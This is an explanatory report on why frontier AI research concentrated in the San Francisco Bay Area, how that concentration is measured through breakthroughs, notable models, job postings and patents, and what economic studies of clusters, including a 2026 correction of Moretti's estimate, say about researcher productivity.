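# The concentration of AI research breakthroughs in California and how other countries have responded

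## How the San Francisco Bay Area became the centre of AI research

Frontier AI research produces the most capable artificial intelligence systems of its time, or the methods behind them. *Leading AI companies*, a tracking page from the research group Epoch AI, credits the most powerful systems to "a handful of companies and research labs". Organisations that train models at or near that level are called frontier labs. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Google DeepMind developed in London, but its owner is based in Mountain View, about 35 miles south of San Francisco. San Francisco and Mountain View are both in the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco and San Jose that includes Silicon Valley.

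The methods that made modern AI systems possible came largely from outside California, above all from Toronto, Montreal, London and Switzerland. But over the previous half century, engineers, chip makers and very rich internet companies had gathered in California, and when the methods began to work, the internet companies hired researchers who had invented them.

### Stanford, chips and the internet

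In the 1940s Stanford was a respectable regional university. Frederick Terman, an electrical engineer there, spent the Second World War running a secret laboratory at Harvard that worked on jamming enemy radar. Terman came home as dean of engineering, convinced that the armed forces would go on paying universities for research in peacetime and that Stanford should get a share. It got a large one. Some of the money bought weapons electronics, and some of it bought basic research, which seeks new knowledge with no particular application in view. (A biologist who studies how geckos cling to walls, out of curiosity, is doing basic research. A company that studies the same gecko to make a better sticky tape is not.)

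Terman also pushed students and professors to start companies nearby. Two former students, William Hewlett and David Packard, had already done so in a Palo Alto garage in 1939, and from the early 1950s Stanford leased land to technology firms. William Shockley, co-inventor of the transistor, opened a semiconductor laboratory in Mountain View in 1956. Eight of his staff left the following year and founded Fairchild Semiconductor, from which Intel and dozens of other chip firms descend.

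The result was a cluster: many firms and workers in one field concentrated in one region. Clusters last because firms are often more productive near others in the same field. Economists call these gains agglomeration economies. A restaurant on a street full of restaurants, for example, can find a new cook quickly and buy from suppliers who already deliver there. One source of these gains is the knowledge spillover, useful knowledge that reaches people who did not pay to produce it, as when a gardener sees that a neighbour's tomatoes grow better under glass.

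At the start of the 1960s, the US government bought nearly every integrated circuit that American companies made. It used them in missiles and the Apollo spacecraft, and paid prices that no radio maker would have paid. It is arguable whether this was industrial policy, meaning government action intended to build up chosen industries, because the Pentagon wanted missiles and the chip industry grew as a side effect.

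The US military also funded artificial intelligence research in the Bay Area. John McCarthy, who coined the field's name for a 1956 summer workshop in New Hampshire, moved from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to Stanford in 1962 and built an AI laboratory there with funding from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A few miles away, the Stanford Research Institute used ARPA money to build Shakey, a wheeled robot that could plan its own route through a room. But ARPA funded similar work at MIT and at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, and Edinburgh had a strong group of its own. Defence funding therefore explains why the Bay Area was one of the early centres of AI, but not why it later moved ahead of the others.

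The internet companies are a better explanation. Yahoo and Google both began as projects by Stanford students in the 1990s, and Facebook moved from Massachusetts to Palo Alto in 2004, the year it was founded. By 2010 such firms held huge amounts of text, pictures and records of what people clicked on. They ran some of the largest computing centres in the world, and their advertising profits could pay for research that might never lead to a product. Nvidia had come out of the local chip industry, and its processors for video-game graphics turned out to suit neural networks, a kind of AI that hardly anyone in the region was then working on.

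### Deep learning came from elsewhere

That kind of AI was deep learning, which uses networks of simple numerical units arranged in many layers. A network learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, by making small adjustments to the strength of the connections between units until its answers improve. The approach was out of fashion for most of the 1990s and 2000s, and it survived where professors persisted with it and had funders willing to wait for results.

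Military money had built up Stanford, but it also helped drive the central figure of deep learning to Canada. Geoffrey Hinton, a British-born researcher, left the United States for the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked the military's role in funding American AI. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported a small network of like-minded scientists under Hinton's direction. One member was Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, whose group published the attention mechanism in 2014. Attention lets a translation program weigh every word of the original sentence as it picks each word of the new one, and today's language models depend on a descendant of it.

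Jürgen Schmidhuber worked at IDSIA, a small institute in Lugano, Switzerland. In 1997, he and Sepp Hochreiter, who was in Munich, published a design for neural networks that can retain information over long sequences. Google and others later used it for speech recognition and translation. Shane Legg earned his doctorate at IDSIA, then met Demis Hassabis at University College London. In 2010, they founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman.

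Some of this work took place in California. David Rumelhart in San Diego co-wrote with Hinton the 1986 paper that made the standard training method popular. Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, at Princeton and brought the project to Stanford. But the breakthrough came from Toronto. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network in the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. With five guesses per picture, the Toronto network missed about 15% of the time and the runner-up about 26%. Krizhevsky had trained the Toronto network on two Nvidia gaming cards.

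### Purchases, hiring and a new laboratory

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever then formed a company, DNNresearch, and auctioned it in late 2012. Google outbid the Chinese search company Baidu and others with a reported $44 million, and announced the purchase in March 2013. DNNresearch had no product, customers or other staff, so Google was in effect paying to hire its three founders. Krizhevsky and Sutskever went to California, while Hinton divided the working year between Google and the university.

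Google made a larger purchase in January 2014, when it bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million, but the researchers stayed in London. Two years later, their program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Human experts at first thought one of AlphaGo's moves, the 37th of its game, was a mistake. Google has now named its new London headquarters partly after that move (Reuters, *Google names London office 'Platform 37' in a nod to railway neighbour*, 2026). British scientists in London did the work, but a Californian company owned it, and ownership matters as much as location for many questions about who benefits from a research centre.

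In December 2013, Facebook hired Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and another veteran of neural networks, to set up a research group. Two years later, a group that included Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in San Francisco as a non-profit laboratory, with pledges of $1 billion. Sutskever left Google to direct its research, and OpenAI recruited people to come to San Francisco. In 2021, according to CoStar, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led a group of researchers out of OpenAI to start Anthropic.

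By then the region was producing basic methods of its own. In 2017 a Google team based mostly in Mountain View published the transformer, the network design used in nearly all of today's large language models. Brookings' *The geography of AI*, an early-2020s study of American metropolitan areas, classed the Bay Area as the country's only "superstar" region.

### Why it mattered that research moved into companies

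The purchases reflected a broader shift in AI research from universities to companies. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025. A model is notable if it meets Epoch AI's published criteria for importance. Ten or fifteen years earlier, a list of important systems would have included many from universities.

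Universities are spread out largely by design. Every country and most American states fund their own, and a professor with a permanent post in Montreal or Lugano has good reason to stay. Companies can put their researchers anywhere, but tend to want them near the executives who set budgets. Rising computing costs also concentrated research. Two gaming graphics cards were enough to train a leading model in 2012, but the computing power for a frontier model now costs far more than any university department can spend, so researchers who want to work at that scale have to join one of the few organisations that can pay for it.

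Secrecy probably adds to the Bay Area's attraction for AI researchers and companies. The Toronto group published its 2012 result, and a competent student anywhere could rebuild the network from the paper. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters, dataset size or length of training for several of their most resource-intensive systems. It seems reasonable to infer that as companies publish less, it matters more where the people who know these details live.

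Corporate research concentrates around corporate headquarters, and it concentrated in California because Google, Facebook and the investors behind OpenAI were already there. The move of AI research into companies does not by itself explain the concentration in California, because China's leading labs are also companies, and China produced the second-largest number of notable models in 2025.

### The labs and their cities in late 2026

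When SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it had to tell investors who its AI business competes with. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and makers of open source models. Adding SpaceX itself, Amazon, the French firm Mistral and some leading Chinese developers gives a fair list of the organisations at or near the frontier of AI.

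| Lab | Headquarters | Main research locations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | San Francisco, with a small group in London |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | San Francisco |
| Google DeepMind | London, with its operational head in Mountain View | London and Mountain View |
| SpaceX's AI unit (formerly xAI) | Palo Alto | Palo Alto |
| Meta (formerly Facebook) | Menlo Park | Menlo Park |
| Microsoft | Redmond, near Seattle | Redmond, Mountain View and London |
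| Amazon | Seattle | Seattle and San Francisco |
| Mistral | Paris | Paris |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | Hangzhou and Beijing |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Hangzhou | Hangzhou and Beijing |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing | Beijing |

Google DeepMind is the hardest lab to place geographically. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its Californian research team and put Hassabis, in London, in charge of both. That arrangement ended in August 2026, when Hassabis handed daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer. Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View and now reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* describes the change as a withdrawal of AI leadership from London. That seems right as a description of who runs Gemini. The shift had begun within the previous year, when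 Kavukcuoglu moved to California and took oversight of Gemini with him.

Google DeepMind remains in London. It employed around 2,000 people in the UK in February 2026, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*, and Hassabis wrote in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would continue to advise the lab's leaders from the new London building. London is still a large centre of frontier research, but its main decisions now come from California.

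OpenAI is growing abroad from a much lower base. It had around 30 researchers in London when it announced in February 2026 that the city would become its largest research hub outside the US (Tech.eu, *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US*, 2026). By April it had about 200 London staff across all roles, and RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* gives the planned office's capacity as 544. The company is also adding 200 jobs and an applied AI laboratory in Dublin (Stan, *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*, 2026). Anthropic chose San Francisco for its laboratory for physical experiments in biology (Moon, *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments*, 2026).

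SpaceX is the most telling case because Musk has been willing to leave California for other purposes. The company moved its headquarters from California to South Texas in 2024. In February 2026 it acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, which trains its Grok models in data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. The AI researchers stayed in Palo Alto. *Inside the real estate supporting SpaceX’s growth ambitions* (Boswell, Carlisle and colleagues, 2026) puts their offices at close to 200,000 square feet. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it keeps the researchers there "to attract and retain top AI research talent". A prospectus is partly salesmanship, but the company has acted consistently with this explanation, putting its rockets and computers where land and power were available and leaving its AI researchers among their competitors.

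Within the Bay Area, AI activity has moved from the older Silicon Valley towns to San Francisco, and may have started to move back slightly. The Real Deal (2025), a property news service, cited figures in which San Francisco's share of the region's AI job postings fell from 96% to 91% over three years, while the share in Santa Clara County, which contains Palo Alto and Mountain View, rose from 3.4% to 8.3%. These figures can hardly include all the AI hiring at Google and Nvidia, both headquartered in Santa Clara County, so the direction of change is more believable than the exact shares.

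## How concentrated AI breakthroughs are, and how this is measured

Developers based in the Bay Area released about half of the notable AI models of 2025. The region's share of a list of famous AI results since 2012 ranges from a third to three quarters, depending on who gets the credit. It has about an eighth of American AI job postings, and the United States as a whole trails China in scientific papers on AI. These figures cover roughly the same years, but they differ because they count different things and use different rules to assign them to places.

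### Fifteen breakthroughs

No official list of AI breakthroughs exists, so any count depends on someone's choice of what to include. The table below includes a result if it introduced a method that developers of later AI systems widely copied, or if it solved a problem that specialists had already identified as hard.

The second test must be strict for 2026, because AI systems solved so many open problems that year. In October, OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once, according to the journalist Kai Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Counting each one would fill the table with OpenAI's results. The table therefore includes only four results from 2026 and leaves out OpenAI's May result on the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which Williams calls "somewhat famous".

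| Year | Result | City of the main work | Owner and its headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest | Toronto | University of Toronto, Toronto |
| 2014 | Attention, for machine translation | Montreal | University of Montreal, Montreal |
| 2015 | ResNet, a design for very deep networks | Beijing | Microsoft, Redmond |
| 2016 | AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol at Go | London | Google, Mountain View |
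| 2017 | The transformer | Mountain View | Google, Mountain View |
| 2020 | GPT-3, a language model that picks up tasks from a few examples | San Francisco | OpenAI, San Francisco |
| 2020 | Denoising diffusion, a method behind many image generators | Berkeley | University of California, Berkeley |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins | London | Google, Mountain View |
| 2022 | InstructGPT, a language model trained on people's ratings of its answers | San Francisco | OpenAI, San Francisco |
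| 2024 | o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering | San Francisco | OpenAI, San Francisco |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with a published training method | Hangzhou and Beijing | DeepSeek, Hangzhou |
| 2026 | Disproof of the Jacobian conjecture | San Francisco* | Anthropic, San Francisco |
| 2026 | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | San Francisco* | OpenAI, San Francisco |
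| 2026 | Refutation of the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses | San Francisco*, with New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts | Anthropic, San Francisco |
| 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | San Francisco* | Anthropic, San Francisco |

An asterisk marks a result placed at its lab's main site, on the assumption that the people involved worked there.

Crediting each result to the city where people did the work gives the Bay Area nine of the fifteen. Crediting it to the owner's headquarters gives the Bay Area eleven, because AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 move from London to Mountain View. The choice of method matters more for other countries. Under the headquarters count, Britain drops from two results to none and China from two to one, while the American total rises from nine to twelve.

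Kaiming He and three colleagues designed ResNet at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, so China loses credit for it when breakthroughs are counted by company headquarters. Very deep networks were hard to train, and the group added connections that let a signal skip over layers. This let them train a 152-layer network, which won the 2015 ImageNet contest with an error rate of about 3.6%, compared with AlexNet's 15% three years earlier. Microsoft owned the work, but within about a year all four researchers had left. Kaiming He went to Facebook in California, and the other three went to Chinese start-ups. Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond is therefore a poor indicator of where the skill behind ResNet was.

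The Bay Area's share of the results in the table has grown over time. It produced only one of the five results up to 2017 (the transformer) but eight of the ten since 2020, if the asterisked cities are right.

A different selection would change these shares somewhat. The table omits two strong candidates: generative adversarial networks, an image-making method from Montreal in 2014, and latent diffusion, a method developed mainly in Munich and used in Stable Diffusion. Adding both would give the Bay Area nine of seventeen results by city and eleven of seventeen by headquarters.

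### Who produced the results of 2026

The asterisks apply to four of the Bay Area's nine results in the count by city. In these four, an AI system did much of the intellectual work, so it could also be credited, along with the authors and the owner.

The Jacobian conjecture was a claim about which systems of polynomial formulas can be run in reverse. Scientific American reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved it with an equation short enough to fit in a tweet, days before the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. Press coverage of the result gives nearly all the credit to Anthropic's model.

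The October result is harder to place. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network. Computer scientists had assumed that no method could be substantially faster than the known ones, and they had built many other results on that assumption. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (October 2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, refuted it for both problems. The exponents that govern running time fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for shortest paths. (Doubling the length of a list used to multiply the work by 4, and now multiplies it by about 3.998. The gain has no practical use, but the assumption ruled out any gain of this kind.)

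According to a note by Vassilevska Williams on the write-up, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman then simplified and strengthened it. Alman is at Columbia University in New York and Vassilevska Williams is at MIT. A conventional count by authors' addresses would therefore credit this result to the East Coast and reduce the Bay Area's total to eight.

Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge, whom Anthropic describes as one of its mathematicians, worked with Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisation behind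 Lean and the Mathlib Initiative confirmed the proof the next day.

The employer is in San Francisco, but whether the achievement belongs there depends on how much of it was Claude's. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026) that no current system could have found the proof alone and that Alpöge guided the work over several months. If Marcus is right, the achievement belongs to the city where Alpöge was working, which may not have been San Francisco. On the same day, Alpöge also announced a stronger solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge's partner in that work was Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University.

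If all four results turned out to come from people working elsewhere, the Bay Area would have five of the fifteen by city but still eleven by headquarters. The headquarters count is more robust, but it measures only who owns the work. The gap between the two counts will probably widen if mathematicians and scientists elsewhere keep getting results with Californian models.

### Notable models

Epoch AI's list of notable models is longer than any table of breakthroughs and depends less on one writer's judgment. But its staff still choose the models by hand, for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or heavy citation, among other criteria. They keep adding old models as well as new ones.

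The research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses the list as it stood on 12 February 2026. Of 95 notable models from 2025, it credits 50 to the United States, 30 to China, 5 to South Korea, and one each to Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Some accounts give China 31, probably because they include Hong Kong. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it belongs to an institution there, so a joint project can count for two countries.

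One British model in a year is surprisingly few for the country where DeepMind began. The likely reason is that the chapter counts DeepMind's research as Google's and so assigns it to the United States, where Google has its headquarters.

The chapter gives no figure for California, but gives a count for each of the 20 leading organisations. Grouping the organisations by headquarters produces the following totals.

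| Place | Organisations and their notable models in 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | OpenAI 19, Google 12, Anthropic 7, xAI 5, Meta 3, Nvidia 2 | 48 |
| Hangzhou | Alibaba 11, DeepSeek 4, Ant Group 1 | 16 |
| Beijing | Tsinghua University 4, ByteDance 3, Moonshot 3, Z.ai 3, Baidu 1 | 14 |
| Seoul | LG AI Research 4 | 4 |
| Elsewhere in the US | University of Illinois 3, Allen Institute for AI 1 | 4 |
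| Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hong Kong | MiniMax 2, two university institutes 1 each | 4 |

The Bay Area's 48 models are 51% of the world total and nearly all of the official American total of 50. The Bay Area count is approximate. It may be too high, because the American organisations in the table add up to 52 models, so some joint projects must appear twice. It may also be too low, because a Californian developer with a single model could have missed the top 20.

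Google is again the largest uncertainty, because there is no fair way to divide its models between London and Mountain View. Assigning all 12 to London would overstate London's share, but it gives a lower limit for the Bay Area of 36 of 95 models, or 38%, which is still more than twice as many as Hangzhou has.

American models come almost entirely from one region, while China's come mainly from two cities about 700 miles apart that contribute about equally. On this measure, the United States is much more concentrated than China, though a study of patents (below) appears to find the opposite.

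The Californian lead used to be larger. Stanford HAI also ranks organisations by their number of notable models from 2014 to 2025. The top 20 have 661 models, and the Californian ones (Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia, Stanford, Berkeley, Anthropic and Salesforce) have 436, or 66%. In 2025 alone, the Californian share of the top 20's models was 53%. Alibaba is the main reason for the difference, because 11 of its 25 notable models since 2014 came out that year.

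The count gives every model equal weight, although OpenAI's 19 entries cannot all be equally important. A company that releases many versions of a model also has more chances to make the list than one that releases a single large system each year. The count does not measure how far the Bay Area's best model was ahead of Hangzhou's.

### Job postings

Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) found that 13% of AI-related job postings in the United States were in the Bay Area. Brookings scored 195 metropolitan areas on 14 measures of talent, innovation and use of AI, then sorted them into six groups. San Francisco and San Jose were again the only two in the top group, "Superstars". The next group, 28 "Star Hubs", also did well in all three areas, but less strongly.

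The San Francisco and San Jose areas have 13% of AI job postings, a much smaller share than the half recorded for the world's notable models. But only about 2% of Americans live in these areas, so they have six or seven times as many postings as their population would predict.

The difference between 13% and 51% comes mostly from what counts as an "AI-related" job. The category includes jobs at a bank in Charlotte that wants someone to fit a fraud-detection model and at a hospital that needs an engineer to connect a chatbot to its records. Frontier labs employ few people compared with all the organisations that use AI, so doubling their hiring would hardly change the national total. Job postings are therefore a good guide to where Americans can find work in AI but a weak guide to where breakthroughs happen.

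An earlier Brookings study, *How to prevent a winner-take-most outcome for the U.S. AI economy* (Muro and Liu, 2021), came closer to measuring research. It reported that 15 metropolitan areas had 40% to 50% of American AI research and 50% to 60% of AI firms and hiring. The 15 included San Francisco and San Jose, along with Boston, New York, Seattle and Austin, which all have strong universities and offices of large technology companies. Research was slightly less concentrated than business, probably because universities are more spread out than companies.

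Muro and Liu warned of a "winner-take-most" economy. Four years later, Brookings found the Bay Area still dominant and described the spread of activity beyond the main centres as only "modest", though it expected cheap generative AI tools to spread activity further. Both studies covered only the United States, so they don't show how California compares with other countries.

### Patents

Patents cover more inventions than a list of models does, and they include dates and addresses, but they have no reliable label showing which ones are about AI. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) identified AI patents by training a language model on patents that people had already sorted by hand. In tests, 97% of the patents the model flagged were about AI, and it found 91% of the AI patents in the sample. The corresponding figures for the US patent office's own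 software were 40.5% and 37.5%. The researchers then ran their model on American patents from 1976 to 2023 and Chinese patents from 2010 to 2023.

To track geography, they identified ten "pioneer hubs" in each country: the places with the most AI patents in the first five years of the data. They then calculated a diffusion share for each year:

D = new AI patents from outside the ten pioneer hubs ÷ all new AI patents

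If a country grants 1,000 AI patents in a year and owners outside the ten early hubs hold 480 of them, D is 48%. A high value means that the hubs have lost share to other places.

In the United States, D rose from 28% around 1980 to about 35% in 2005 and 48% in 2010. The rise then almost stopped, and D was still near 50% in 2023. In China, D rose from about 13% to 26% (the paper also gives 15% as the starting point). AI patents were less spread out than other patents in both countries.

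By these figures, ten cities still account for about three quarters of China's new AI patents, while ten American areas account for half of America's. Yet Fang and colleagues describe Chinese AI patenting as "more geographically diffuse", referring to the trend. The share from outside the top ten doubled within two decades in China and was still rising when the data ended, while the American share had been flat for 13 years. The paper's maps also show new clusters in inland provincial capitals, to which the Chinese government has tried to spread research.

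It would be more accurate to say that China is spreading faster than the United States at present. Even that speed is less unusual than it looks, because the United States kept up about the same pace for three decades. The American share rose by 20 percentage points between 1981 and 2010, and the Chinese share rose by about 13 points between 2005 and 2023, both about 0.7 points a year.

The two levels are also hard to compare. The American units are commuting areas, which group together towns whose residents work in the same place, while the Chinese units are prefecture-level cities, which are administrative districts. America's ten hubs were the leaders of the late 1970s, before the personal computer industry had grown up, while China's were the leaders of the 2000s. American inventors have had more than 40 years to move away from their starting points, so one would expect them to have moved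 further than Chinese inventors.

D's deeper limitation for studying California is that it measures movement away from old centres, which can happen without any spreading out. If every AI company in the country moved to a single town outside the ten hubs, D would jump to 100% even though concentration would be complete. D also groups the Bay Area with nine other places, and the study gives no percentage for California alone. Its maps suggest that the Bay Area and the north-eastern corridor dominated from the start and grew denser.

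### Owners' addresses and inventors' addresses

Fang and colleagues assign each patent to its owner's address, which for a large company is often its headquarters. An invention by Google's engineers in Zurich can therefore be counted in Mountain View. The rule can also undercount California. IBM has a research laboratory in San Jose, but inventions made there can be counted in New York, where the company has its headquarters in Armonk. IBM and Microsoft, both based outside California, are regularly at or near the top of the study's American rankings.

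This could explain part of the American plateau. After 2010, large technology companies opened or expanded engineering offices in many cities. If those offices produced patents that headquarters owned, inventive work could have kept spreading while D stayed flat. The timing fits, since the most prolific 1% of owners held a growing share of American AI patents until the mid-2010s, when their share peaked at just over half. But D would also have stayed flat if invention had stopped spreading. American patents list the inventors' home towns, so recalculating D from those addresses could distinguish between the two explanations.

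The rule probably distorts China's figures less, because universities and state-owned companies own many of the leading Chinese AI patents, and a university's inventors generally work in the same city as the university. Some of the contrast between the static pattern in America and the spreading one in China may therefore come from differences in who owns patents. It is impossible to tell how much from owners' addresses alone.

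Patents also capture little of what frontier labs do. The leading American patent owners that Fang and colleagues name include IBM, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Samsung and Intel, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which together produced 26 notable models in 2025. Labs that keep their methods secret have almost no patents, so the patent figures mainly reflect the work of established technology companies.

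### California, or the United States and China

Of the measures here, the breakthroughs since 2020 and the notable models come closest to counting frontier AI research. Under either way of assigning credit, both support the claim that this research is concentrated in California, unless most of the people behind the 2026 results worked elsewhere.

The notable models support a stronger claim about the United States and China, which together produced up to 80 of the 95 models in 2025, or 84%. Fang and colleagues note that the two countries also account for most of the world's AI patent filings, but their figures cannot separate the Bay Area from Boston or New York, so they support only the claim about the two countries. The job data show that the Bay Area is the leading American centre, though most of the work is elsewhere.

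AI papers are less concentrated in the United States than notable models are. Stanford HAI attributes 17.8% of the AI publications of 2024 to China, 11.1% to Europe, 7.6% to India and 7.3% to the United States. It could not place 39% of them, so the true shares are higher, and the database covers only work in English. The most-cited papers are a better guide to quality, and China's share of the top 100 rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. A government could reasonably conclude from paper counts that the United States had already lost its lead, or from counts of notable models that almost no one outside California and two Chinese cities was competing.

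## Why researchers produce more near others in their field

The Bay Area is one of the most expensive places in the world to employ a researcher. The usual explanation for why companies still put their AI teams there is that researchers produce more when many others in their field work nearby. Economists have tested this mainly on inventors with patents. The best-known estimate of the effect, from 2021, was seriously challenged in 2026.

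### Marshall's three reasons

In 1890 the English economist Alfred Marshall tried to explain why trades settled in particular towns and stayed for generations. Workers go where many employers want their skill, and employers go where those workers are. Specialised suppliers set up close to their customers. Marshall also wrote that in such a town "the mysteries of the trade become no mysteries", because knowledge spreads among the people who work there.

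The argument about workers fits AI labs well. Few people anywhere have kept a training run going for months across tens of thousands of chips, and a lab that needs such a person will find more candidates in the Bay Area than elsewhere. A researcher there whose employer fails can join another lab without moving. Being near suppliers matters less, because a lab can use computers in Tennessee over a network, and the chips inside them come from Taiwan.

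Shared knowledge probably matters a good deal, but it is hard to observe. Labs rarely publish their failures, for example, but a researcher might hear over dinner that a rival lab spent three months on an idea that didn't work, and drop the same idea.

### Following patent citations

American patents must cite the earlier inventions they build on, so their citations partly record what inventors learn from each other. Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993) used these citations to test whether inventors learn more from people nearby.

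Counting local citations alone would overstate how much knowledge travels locally. Car patents from Detroit would often cite other Detroit patents even if no two engineers there ever spoke, because so much of the car industry is in Detroit. So for each patent that cited an earlier one, the three economists found a control patent of about the same date, in the same technology class, that did not cite the earlier patent. Suppose that 8 of every 100 citing patents come from the same city as the original, but only 3 of every 100 controls do. The industry's geography accounts for 3 of the 8, and the other 5 are evidence that knowledge travelled locally.

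Citing patents came from the same place as the patents they cited more often than control patents did, and the gap was clearest within metropolitan areas. It faded very slowly over time. More basic inventions spread no faster than others.

The method depends on how closely the controls match. Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean argued in 2005 that the technology classes were too broad, and when they used narrower ones, the local effect within the United States disappeared. The original three replied in the same journal, but the dispute has not been fully settled. *Localized Knowledge Spillovers*, a later study in the same style, drew its boundaries around clusters of research labs instead of cities or states, and again linked clustering to local flows of knowledge. Citations are a rough measure because patent examiners add some that the inventor didn't know about.

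### Moretti's estimate

Citations also cannot show how much being in a cluster increases a person's output. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) tried to measure this for the top tenth of inventors by number of patents, 109,846 people who worked in the United States between 1971 and 2007. Moretti divided the country into 179 city regions and patents into five fields, and defined a cluster as one field in one city region in one year, such as computer science in the Bay Area in 2007. Moretti located inventors by their home addresses, which avoids the problem with company headquarters in Fang and colleagues' work on AI patents.

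The main equation has this form:

ln(inventor's patents in a year) = α × ln(cluster size) + controls

Cluster size is the number of other inventors in the cluster as a share of all inventors in that field and year. The number α is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity associated with a one per cent change in another.

Talented people may move to large clusters, so a simple comparison between places could credit a cluster for ability its residents already had. The controls remove part of this problem. One compares each inventor's output only with their own output in other years. Others account for differences between employers, lasting local strengths such as Stanford's engineering department, and anything that affects a whole city at once, such as a new airport.

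In a working paper, Moretti (2019) estimates that doubling the size of a cluster is associated with about 4.7% more patents per inventor (an elasticity of 0.0662). That is a small gain, but the Bay Area is several doublings larger than an ordinary cluster. In 2007 it had 26.1% of US computer science inventors, about 47 times the 0.56% it would have had if they were spread evenly over 179 cities.

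If Moretti's estimate is right, spreading computer scientists evenly across cities would cut the output of those in the Bay Area by 22.52% and raise the output of those in Memphis by 23.02%. Far more inventors live in large clusters than in small ones, so the losses would outweigh the gains, and doing the same in every field would reduce total American patents by 11.07%. A government that wants to spread research out could do so with a much smaller loss by moving each cluster only halfway to the average size, which would reduce patents by about 2.5%.

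The controls don't rule out two other explanations. Employers in large clusters might spot and hire people who are about to do well, or a local subsidy for one field might raise both the number of inventors and their output. To test the first, Moretti looked at the years around a change in cluster size, including changes caused by moving to another city, and found that output rose in the year of the change and not before.

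Moretti used an instrumental variable, something that changes the size of a cluster but should not otherwise affect an inventor's output. For example, Microsoft had three computer science inventors in Boston in 1996. When Microsoft was growing everywhere else, its Boston office was likely to grow too, for reasons unrelated to Boston. Moretti used this kind of growth to predict changes in cluster size, then checked whether inventors at other local firms became more productive. The resulting elasticity, based on year-to-year changes, was 0.0307.

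### Errors in the study

Both tests failed when Wiebe (2026) reran them for a comment printed in July 2026 by the American Economic Review, which had also published Moretti's article. Moretti's test of people who moved did not use the change in cluster size that came from moving. When Wiebe included that change, it had no detectable effect on output. In the instrumental-variable test, Moretti had not sorted the data by city, so the program subtracted one city's figure from another's instead of subtracting last year's figure from this year's. After Wiebe sorted the data correctly, the estimate was no longer statistically different from zero.

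This does not prove that clusters have no effect. Wiebe points out that the data may record some moves wrongly, which would hide a real gain. For example, patents from Fremont, a Bay Area city, carry three different region codes, so an inventor who never left Fremont could seem to have moved.

Wiebe's appendix also notes that Moretti's code produced a slightly different dataset each time it ran. As a result, the published article gives the main elasticity as 0.0676 in one place and 0.0662 in another. The estimate from Wiebe's rebuilt data is 0.0588.

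Moretti made a more important error in measuring patent quality. He reported that patents from larger clusters received more citations each. He used the logarithm of citation counts, but zero has no logarithm, so he added 0.00001 to every count. This gave enormous weight to the difference between a patent with no citations and a patent with one. Wiebe used a method that doesn't require this addition and found that patents from larger clusters received fewer citations each, perhaps because companies there file more weak patents to use in lawsuits.

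Some corrections make clusters look more powerful. Moretti found roughly the same elasticity in small and large clusters, but Wiebe found 0.0192 in the smallest quarter of clusters and 0.1432 in the largest. Spreading inventors evenly would then reduce top inventors' patents by 9% to 35%, depending on which elasticities one uses. Outside the top tenth of inventors, the overall elasticity was slightly negative, at −0.0346. If these relationships are causal, the people who gain from a place like the Bay Area are those who were already very productive.

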